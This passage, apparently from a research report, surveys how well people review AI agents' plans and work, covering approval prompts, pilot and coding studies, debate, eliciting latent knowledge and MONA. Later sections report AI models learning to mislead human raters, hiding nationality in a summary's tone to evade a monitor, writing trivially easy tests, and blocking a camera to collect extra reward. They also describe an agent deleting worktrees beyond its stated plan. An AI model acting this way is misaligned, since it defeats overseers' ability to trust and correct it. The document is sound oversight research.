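Yan's results do not support the idea that people review more carefully when they see fewer prompts. In a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten to the user, including all seven unauthorised ones. These users stopped 54% of the unauthorised actions, no better than the 60% among people who saw every prompt.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. On average they saw 11 prompts instead of 18, but they stopped only 40% of the unauthorised actions. Most of the rest went ahead because users approved them when asked. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't confirm this. Some of the group also joined in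 a later round without random assignment.

These results don't rule out a benefit over a full working day. People who approved every action spent less than two and a half minutes on approvals in total, which is hardly enough time to get tired.

Filtering prompts also changes what the reviewer can contribute. Suppose that ten of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and that an automated check flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. A person who reviews only the flagged commands sees about 109 prompts, of which about nine are dangerous, and should be more alert because dangerous commands are no longer rare. But if the person stops 60% of the dangerous commands they see, only about five of the original ten are stopped, whereas blocking every flagged command would stop about nine. The person's main contribution is then to let some of the roughly 100 flagged safe commands run, but some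 dangerous ones run too.

There is less evidence on when to ask for approval. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished task. This preference makes sense because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows, but it doesn't show that people catch more mistakes this way.

The most promising way to keep reviewers alert may be to give them more to find. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 test displays that contained a T, and pointing it out after each answer, helped the students find more of the Ts in the other displays without more false alarms. Several other remedies have failed, including forcing people to wait before they answered and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet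 looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies in an earlier series of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and that these increased false alarms.

Many countries already require airport screening software to add images of fake weapons to scans of passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards that they were fake. A coding agent could likewise occasionally show a fake dangerous command, without ever running it. This would also measure each user's detection rate, much as Anthropic's experiment did for its testers.

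However, the tests would have to resemble the real dangers. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters, the tests mainly helped them find the letter that appeared in the tests more often. Practice with fake mass deletions might do little to help a user notice that a harmless-looking report contains the raw invoices.

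## How well people judge long plans and finished work

A reviewer can also approve a bad plan after studying it carefully. Reviewers notice some flaws only if they ask the right question, such as what happens if the weather forecast is wrong, and they may see no reason to ask it when the plan is neatly organised. This happened to professional pilots in the 1990s and now happens to people who use AI assistants and coding agents.

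### Pilots and a computer's route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four simulated cases in which a flight ran into bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten drew new routes on a map, while a program worked out the fuel, arrival times and altitudes. Another ten could also have the program find the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had the same tools as the second group, but the program showed them a suggested route as soon as each case opened.

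For the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together, because it treated the forecast as certain. A western route was clearly better.

| What the pilots could do | Chose the bad eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Draw their own routes | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Also ask for a route | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
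| Also see a suggestion at once | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With groups this small, chance could explain the difference between one pilot and four. How the pilots reached their decisions is more informative. Nine of the ten who saw the computer's suggestion at once still worked out alternatives. But several of them drew a western route and rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence towards the end. They then went back to the computer's route without judging it as strictly. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

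Another flight showed why drawing a route might help. All 30 pilots went north around a line of storms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it offered, which passed fairly close to the storms. Six of the ten who drew their own stayed farther away. The pilots who drew routes had to pick each waypoint in turn, so they zoomed in and saw how near the storms would be, which led some to wonder whether the storms might move. Most of the other 20 checked the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable that day, but a pilot making the same quick check would also accept a dangerous one.

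Drawing routes by hand also had drawbacks. On a third flight, four of the ten pilots who did so chose a southern route that took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel, and three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who had more help from the computer, 19 went north. The computer's suggestions therefore improved some decisions and made others worse.

The experts disagreed on the last flight. Seventeen went north of a storm, ten went south and three flew over it. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving toward it. Nobody can calculate a false rejection rate for a plan like that without first deciding how much risk is acceptable to save that time and fuel.

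### Consenting to what the automation proposes

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) examines level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts only if the person approves. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instructions conflicted with each other or the aircraft's systems were about to carry one out incorrectly.

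The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how pilots of highly automated aircraft look at particular displays to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. Pilots who check this way are likely to notice a missing action but can easily overlook an extra one. On some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent. A pilot who looks for the new runway will find it and have no reason to check the restrictions. Pilots can also miss errors when they look in the right place.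 In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Telling people to distrust the machine may not solve this. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on the same problem, reports that high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts, but so did low trust in the automation. One guess is that pilots who distrust a system also know less about what it will do.

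AI agents also take extra actions that people don't expect. One agent, for example, deleted worktrees using an option its proposal had not mentioned. Someone who checks an agent's report against a ten-step plan will look for those ten steps and may not notice an eleventh.

### Editing an AI assistant's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people recruited online used an AI agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, and the others had to accept it unchanged. Within each half, some participants approved or corrected every action during execution, while the rest let the agent run by itself, making four groups of 60 to 64 people.

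The researchers chose three tasks with flawed initial plans and three with correct ones, and rated the plans from 1 to 5. The trust figures in the table come from the two groups that could not edit.

| Task | Initial plan | People who trusted it | Plan after editing | Correct results, no user control | Correct results, users controlled both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 80–89% | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
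| Pay a credit card | 3 | 79–89% | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90–97% | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 84–87% | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

On average, people who could not edit distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones. By the formula in the first section, their sensitivity was zero, so their answers did not distinguish correct plans from flawed ones.

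That is a little harsh on the participants. They had to say whether the plan could lead to a correct result, and the flawed credit card plan did so 78% of the time. But the currency plan never worked without editing, because it put two transactions into one step and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Participants who could edit had learned this rule in a tutorial and could have fixed the plan by splitting the step in two, but the agent got the task right for only 10% to 13% of them.

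Editing also made good plans worse. For the alarms, the success rate was 89% to 95% with the original plan and 75% to 82% when users could change it. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. Some thought the plans were far too detailed and may have removed necessary details as a result.

Letting users control the execution helped most in the task about a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When users left the plan alone but checked each action, correct results rose from 6% to 23%, though most people still missed the mistake.

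Across all six tasks, the agent got 54% right by itself and 56% when users controlled both stages, a difference that chance could explain. Users who took part in planning or execution were less confident in that stage and found the work more demanding. Their trust did not become more accurate. In every group, about half of the judgments matched the quality of the plan, which is what would happen if people trusted nearly every plan and half the plans were good.

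The participants had little at stake. They earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and nobody was exchanging their own money. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model. A current model would make fewer mistakes like the one in the currency plan, but the remaining mistakes might be harder to see.

### Finished code with hidden defects

People reviewing finished work can run it, which people reviewing a plan can't do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well programmers use this advantage. Thirty-six people, most with intermediate skills, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and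 did not prove the code correct.

One task, for example, was to add up what each gym member owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with hidden defects and traced how far the programmer got in each.

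| What the programmer did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects by other routes, making 28 in all, or 39%.

The programmers checked further in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness explains little of this. Most failures came from checks unrelated to what could go wrong, such as asking the agent to check its own code. With the same success rate at the later stages, checking further in all 71 tasks would have raised the number of defects fixed this way from 26 to about 28. Making all 65 further checks relevant would have raised it to about 42. A reminder to be careful would therefore achieve much less than a hint about what to test. In five tasks, the programmer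 had output on the screen that revealed the defect but did not understand it.

The programmers rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed the defect or missed it. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the one they fixed. But these ratings are useful only for comparing one person's reviews with each other, because someone who generally claims to be thorough isn't necessarily more thorough than a colleague.

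The type of defect mattered a great deal. Nine of 12 programmers fixed the refund problem, but only one of 12 fixed code that merged back-to-back gym classes into a single booking. The overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so readers can't use it to predict how people would do with a different set.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but a single task with correct code may be enough to end the effect. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11 (9%). This evidence is weak because only six people contributed to the second figure, and detection was about the same overall before and after a visible failure.

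Halfway through the experiment, the programmers learned how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They recognised more of the defects, though they checked no more often than before. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the experiment had no comparison group without feedback. Suspicion may also explain part of it, because one participant started to think there might be "a trap in the questions". Programmers seldom get such quick feedback at work, where a hidden defect may not cause trouble for months.

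People may have been more alert than usual in the experiment because two-thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong. But one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks seemed unimportant.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it while it worked.

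Many developers put real effort into the plan by questioning the agent's design, writing a crucial piece of code themselves, or dividing the work into parts small enough to test separately. This is probably more useful than a yes-or-no decision at the end, because developers who help make the plan have to think about the choices in it, as the pilots did when they drew their own routes.

But some developers then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." This is risky because agents often depart from their plans. Developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, although the supplied checks missed all 71 hidden defects in the experiment. Others skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent when it used a language or library they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, which he had not known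 a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and they have a point. Developers find unfamiliar code slow to read, and they may have to reread all of it after each fix because the agent might have changed other parts too. One developer did read and approve every line, since colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. The shortcuts save a lot of time and are reasonable for a prototype that nobody will depend on, but for software that handles payments, they leave much of the review to tests that may not cover refunds.

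### When the work takes days

The tasks in these studies were short. Programmers spent between six and ten minutes on the average task with a hidden defect, and the developers in the interviews mostly gave their agents small jobs. Agents can now do much longer tasks. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months.

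A reviewer can go through an hour's work properly in half an hour, but if the task would take a person 27 hours, half an hour is less than 2% of that time. A review even a tenth as long as the task now takes 2.7 hours. If the trend continues for another year, tasks will be about ten times as long, and a review at that rate will take 27 hours.

An agent might search for days and produce only a one-line fix to review, but several days' work on a billing system will probably include hundreds of decisions like the one about refunds, and the reviewer has to guess which went wrong. A developer could divide 27 hours of work into half-hour pieces, as the interviewees did with smaller projects, but that would require 54 reviews and bring back the problem of repeated approvals.

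Agents also fail often at the limit of their ability, since a model's time horizon is by definition the task length at which it fails half the time. If all those failures were hidden and the reviewer caught 39% of them, about 30% of all results would be wrong and still pass review. In practice, some failures are obvious, and sensible users mostly assign easier tasks. The estimate is still a rough guide to how much people may be asking of the reviewer when they give an agent the longest task it can manage.

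Reviewers may also get worse over time. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who use agents a lot lose the skills they need to oversee them. This is an old worry about automation, and they collect evidence for it from several fields but do not test it on agents. One regular AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said "my coding skills are getting rusty".

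### Experts with enough time

Few of these studies tested the kind of reviewer that safety proposals tend to assume, an expert with plenty of time and one important plan. The flight-planning study came closest, giving pilots roughly an hour and a half for four flights. Of the ten pilots who saw the bad suggestion immediately, six rejected it. That is far better than the online participants did with the currency plan, but the other four pilots, who were also experienced, chose to fly between two severe thunderstorms.

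Skill seems to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers. More time probably helps too, since the 757 pilots missed more conflicts when they had less time. The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but this difference exaggerates the benefit of time because those who found a defect then had to fix it.

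More time helps little if the reviewer spends it on the wrong checks. Some of the physicists who examined radiotherapy plans in detail still missed every wrong margin, and an expert with a whole day could make the same mistake.

Reviewers might use the time better by working out what the plan should contain before looking at it. A pilot could sketch a rough route before opening the computer's suggestion, which would combine the closer look at the weather with the computer's fuel savings. None of these studies tested that order. Nobody can sketch a 27-hour programming task in advance, but an expert could list a dozen cases that the result has to handle, including a refund that cancels a charge, and try them before reading the agent's account of what it did.

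## When checking a plan is easier than making one

Many safety proposals rest on the hope that judging a plan takes less skill than producing one. If so, people could review the plans of an AI far more capable than they are. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find subtle bugs in the code, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Similarly, a team of engineers needs years to write a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. That quick check wouldn't show whether the site leaks passwords, though.

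### Finding a plan and checking one

For a simple kind of planning, computer scientists can describe the difference between checking a plan and making one exactly. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) treats the world as a finite list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it has any effect, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. The planner must find a series of actions that leads from the initial state to the goals.

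In one of Bylander's examples, block C stands on block A, and A and B stand on a table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. One plan is to move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. To check it, a program goes through the steps in order, confirming that each action's preconditions hold and updating the list of conditions. It then compares the final list with the goals. The work grows in proportion to the number of steps.

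Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. Bylander proved that even deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, with no limit on time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for one of them would provide a fast method for every problem in the class. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists.

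Planning needs little memory but may need a great deal of time. With *n* conditions, the world has 2ⁿ possible states, and the shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To check whether a plan leads from one state to another, a program can try every possible halfway state and repeat the check on each half. Each round halves the length, so the program needs to store only about *n* states at once, but it may have to try an enormous number of halfway states.

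The problem is still this hard when each action has only two preconditions and two postconditions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) builds on that result more than thirty years later.

Some planning is easy. A program can always solve a blocks problem by putting every block on the table and building the stacks from the bottom, although finding the shortest plan is hard. The best case for a reviewer is when actions can make conditions true but never false, because a plan then needs no more steps than there are conditions. Such a plan may still be very hard to find, but it is short enough to check quickly.

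### A million correct moves

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is an example of a problem with a long plan. The player has to move a stack of discs, largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the others back on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, the fewest possible.

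| Discs | Moves | Time to check at one move per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 12 days without a break |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 34 years |

A computer programmed with the rule can write out the 20-disc plan almost instantly, so for a human reviewer this plan is much easier to make than to check. The reviewer could check the moves with a program, or check the rule instead. The rule works for 20 discs if it works for 19, for 19 if it works for 18, and so on down to one. Machine-checked proofs extend this idea to harder problems, but few plans for a hospital or a company follow from a rule that fits in one sentence.

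Checking also requires a model of the world and a full statement of what people don't want. Bylander's list contains every relevant condition, and his basic model has no indirect side effects. Suppose a robot plans to empty a room for painters by moving the furniture into the corridor, where the sofa will block a fire exit. Every action is possible and the room ends up empty, so the checking program will approve the plan unless someone has already put a condition about fire exits on its list.

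### Could people check the plans that matter most?

Yudkowsky thinks people will lack such a model for the most important plans. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), he considers plans powerful enough to stop anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that people can't make such a plan themselves, so the AI would have to rely on facts they don't know, and they could read every step without foreseeing the result. He compares them to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner, who wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold because the design uses physical laws they haven't discovered.

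Yudkowsky argues that if people could foresee all the effects of an AI's plans in some field, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked. This argument applies even when the plans are short and the reviewers are careful.

Thirteenth-century people could test the air conditioner by switching it on and feeling the cold air. Testing a plan can replace understanding it if a failed test does little harm. Yudkowsky worries about plans that can't be tested this way, because he expects the first serious failure to kill everyone.

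Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his view, research and development in almost any field shows that checking work is much easier than producing it. In a later discussion, he said that testing a finished quantum computer is far easier than building one, and that confirming general relativity fits the known data is far easier than devising the theory. He also doubts that safety depends on one enormous plan, because AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risks. If he is right, people may never have to approve the kind of plan Yudkowsky has in mind.

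John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the usual examples are a biased sample. Sudoku belongs to a class of problems called NP, whose correct solutions are easy to check by definition. Outside that class, making can be easier than checking. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but there is no general method for determining whether any given program will stop.

Christiano answered that a reviewer doesn't need a general method, since they can reject any program they don't understand and ask for one that obviously stops. Wentworth objected that a deceptive planner would look for programs that seem obviously to stop but don't. Christiano replied, much as Leike had hoped, that another AI could point out the trick. An attacker needs only one hole in a large program while the defender has to search all of it, but a reported hole is usually easy to confirm. Christiano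 had looked at entries in a contest for malicious code that looks innocent, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks when someone explained them.

The previous section's experiment on hidden defects gives Christiano some support, since programmers usually recognised a defect once they had evidence that revealed it. Wentworth answered that a trick nobody can recognise wouldn't show up as an example, so the lack of examples proves little. Christiano suggested looking for less extreme cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm. People can also settle some disputes by experiment. For example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can use it to break in.

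Wentworth made a broader case in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wrote that if he closely studied almost anything he had bought for his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or chair, he would find flaws he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. He expects the same problem when people delegate AI safety research to AI. A comment below the post describes a product that works only if each of 100 workers does their part correctly. When it fails, a worker may be unable to tell, even in hindsight, whether their own part caused the failure.

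Wentworth's refrigerator shows that checking can be easier than making and still leave serious flaws in place. It doesn't show that making is easier than checking, because the refrigerator is still better than one he could build himself. A safety gate needs checking that is good enough, not just easier than planning.

How reliable review must be depends on whether people can recover from a mistake. Suppose an untrustworthy AI submits ten harmful pieces of work, and reviewers independently have a 50% chance of catching each one. They have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one, which may be enough to expose the AI, but also a 99.9% chance of missing at least one. Christiano argued that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to delegate safely. That is reasonable if people survive the pieces they miss, but not if the first missed piece is fatal. Whether people could survive a miss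 seems to be a larger part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky than how easy checking is.

### The diamond and the camera

Radiotherapy reviewers judge a plan by its predicted result, but that works only if the prediction covers what they care about. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve a plan if the predicted image still shows the diamond. Under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI accurately predicts what the camera will show, and people approve the plan because the diamond appears to be there.

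The AI may well have represented the theft internally to predict the image. Christiano and his co-authors therefore asked how to train a *reporter*, a program that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer. But this could produce a reporter that translates what the AI has worked out about the diamond, or one that predicts what a person would believe after looking at the image.

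Both would give the right answer whenever people know it, so we couldn't tell them apart even after 10,000 correct answers in training. They differ only when the image fools people, which is when people need the reporter most. Extra cameras and sensors would expose simple tricks, but a planner could find ways around those too. Yudkowsky similarly writes in the MIRI essay that nobody knows a test of a webcam image that guarantees the world outside the picture is safe.

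The physicists who missed the wrong CT scan in mock radiotherapy charts faced a milder version of this problem, because they could have compared the scan with the patient's records. In the vault example, nobody has such a record unless the reporter is honest.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Another proposal is to have two AIs debate a plan in front of a human judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a large change to a software project. One AI writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the second disputes a step that uses a library, and the disagreement narrows to which version of the library is installed. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

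In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way this can fail, called the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. Suppose a dishonest AI argues that a plan is safe because 1,000 smaller claims are all true. One of them is false, but neither AI can tell which. The honest AI knows that the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to pick one claim to challenge, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. The judge will probably see that the challenged claim is true and accept the argument. Rejecting every argument of this kind would also mean rejecting sound ones, because an argument with 1,000 true claims can look the same. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

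An earlier remedy required the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the software change, they would have to document why every piece of the code works, and debate would lose most of the efficiency that made it attractive.

In the newer method, *prover-estimator debate*, the prover, Alice, divides her argument into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't show that any of these figures is unreasonable, and Bob wins.

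Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she has a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. An argument that needs all 1,000 claims to be true is unstable. If each claim had a 99.9% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be only 37%. Many overlapping tests of a program can provide a more stable argument, because the case for the program still holds if one test proves little.

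The method protects against obfuscation but falsely rejects more plans, because some correct plans may have no stable argument that the prover can find. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects.

It is also unclear how well the method works in training. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team at Google DeepMind now devotes most of its work on overseeing stronger AIs to experiments with debate, but has not published this work. Their published study of fact-checking gives a reason for caution. Human raters did much better with evidence that an AI had found, but also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and reduce their accuracy.

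### Training a planner to win approval

The reviewer's detection rate depends on the reviewer and the situation, but training the planner can also change it. A planner rewarded for approved plans can learn to make better plans, but it can also learn to make plans whose flaws are harder to find.

Suppose a reviewer initially stops 90% of harmful plans, mostly because they are clumsy, and approves 95% of acceptable ones. One plan in 10,000 is harmful but has a summary so reassuring that the reviewer approves such plans 99% of the time. If each round of training reproduces plans in proportion to their approval rates, the ratio of reassuring harmful plans to acceptable ones grows by about 4% per round. After about 220 rounds, the two are equally common. The clumsy harmful plans have vanished by then, so the same reviewer stops only 1% of harmful plans.

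Real training is more complicated, but it can have this effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a language model better at convincing people that its answers were right without making it better at the tasks. People also became more likely to accept its wrong answers.

Newer experiments show that a model can learn to deceive a monitoring program too. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to process fictional loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow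 did so only 70% of the time.

After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered a penalty, but it had learned to signal nationality through its tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote favorably of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". A reviewer who read either summary alone would have found nothing obviously wrong.

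Punishing a model for what a monitor catches can teach it to avoid being caught. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to weak antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones. They imagine an agent that tries to make money by emailing malicious software. If training penalises the agent whenever a scanner finds the code, it might learn to compress the code so the scanner no longer recognises it.

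### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent this without requiring anyone to detect the deception. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, an action earns credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. At step *i*, the model learns to maximise

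rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

often with less weight on later rewards. An early step that makes later cheating possible therefore earns credit for the cheating. Under MONA, the model learns to maximise only

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where *aᵢ* is the approval of an *overseer*, the person or program that scores each step during training. The overseer estimates how useful the step will be later on, without observing what it actually leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. This resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent from 2014, with a precise training rule and experiments.

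In the loan experiment, the MONA model's reward for writing the summary did not depend on the later decision, so training did not reward it for hiding information there. The model achieved about the best score possible without using nationality. Changing the nationality in an application did not affect its performance but greatly reduced the ordinary model's.

In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned rewards for valid, correct tests and later for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, sometimes with the same answer every time. For instance, if every test of a program that finds the largest number in a list has the answer 5, a program that always prints 5 will pass. The ordinary model earned more reward, but the MONA model's programs did better on separate, high-quality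 tests. Both models had received the same feedback on each step.

The third experiment used a simple simulated grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, where a camera would detect it and end the task. The agent could double its reward by using one box to block the camera's view and then pushing both into the hole. Each box added 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so blocking the camera gave a higher total even if it took 50 extra steps.

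*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original team's released data. Heath also replaced the exact approval scores with a learned model's estimates, which are closer to what a developer would have in practice.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
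| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

MONA also depends on the overseer not using real outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and seeing how well the decision turned out. The trained model again began hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. Getting approval scores from better forecasters could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to reward the summary without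 knowing why.

MONA doesn't stop cheating within a single step either. A model can still flatter a user, make one action look better than it is, or write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints their answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be a severe limit if the model is very capable.

The main drawback of MONA is that, almost by definition, its agents earn less of the measured reward than ordinary ones, because they don't learn plans the overseer cannot understand, even excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. They expected it to become useful when people can no longer trust themselves to recognise bad results.

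A MONA agent can still exceed human ability, because an overseer may recognise a good step they would never have thought of. How far it can exceed human ability depends on how much easier it is to recognise a good step than to think of one, which Christiano and Wentworth disagree about. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. If those players had been its overseers under MONA, AlphaGo would probably have learned not to play it.

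## Simulation, formal checks and automated reviewers

A reviewer who can't judge a plan directly may still be able to judge something simpler made from it, such as a predicted result, a one-line guarantee or a list of assumptions. The reviewer then has to trust whatever produced the simpler version. Alternatively, a second judge, usually an AI, can advise the reviewer or take over the review.

### Running the plan in a simulator

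A simulator takes a plan, a starting state and a model of how the world responds, and predicts what will happen. The engineers who sent Perseverance its AI-planned route used one to see where the rover would end up instead of working it out from the commands.

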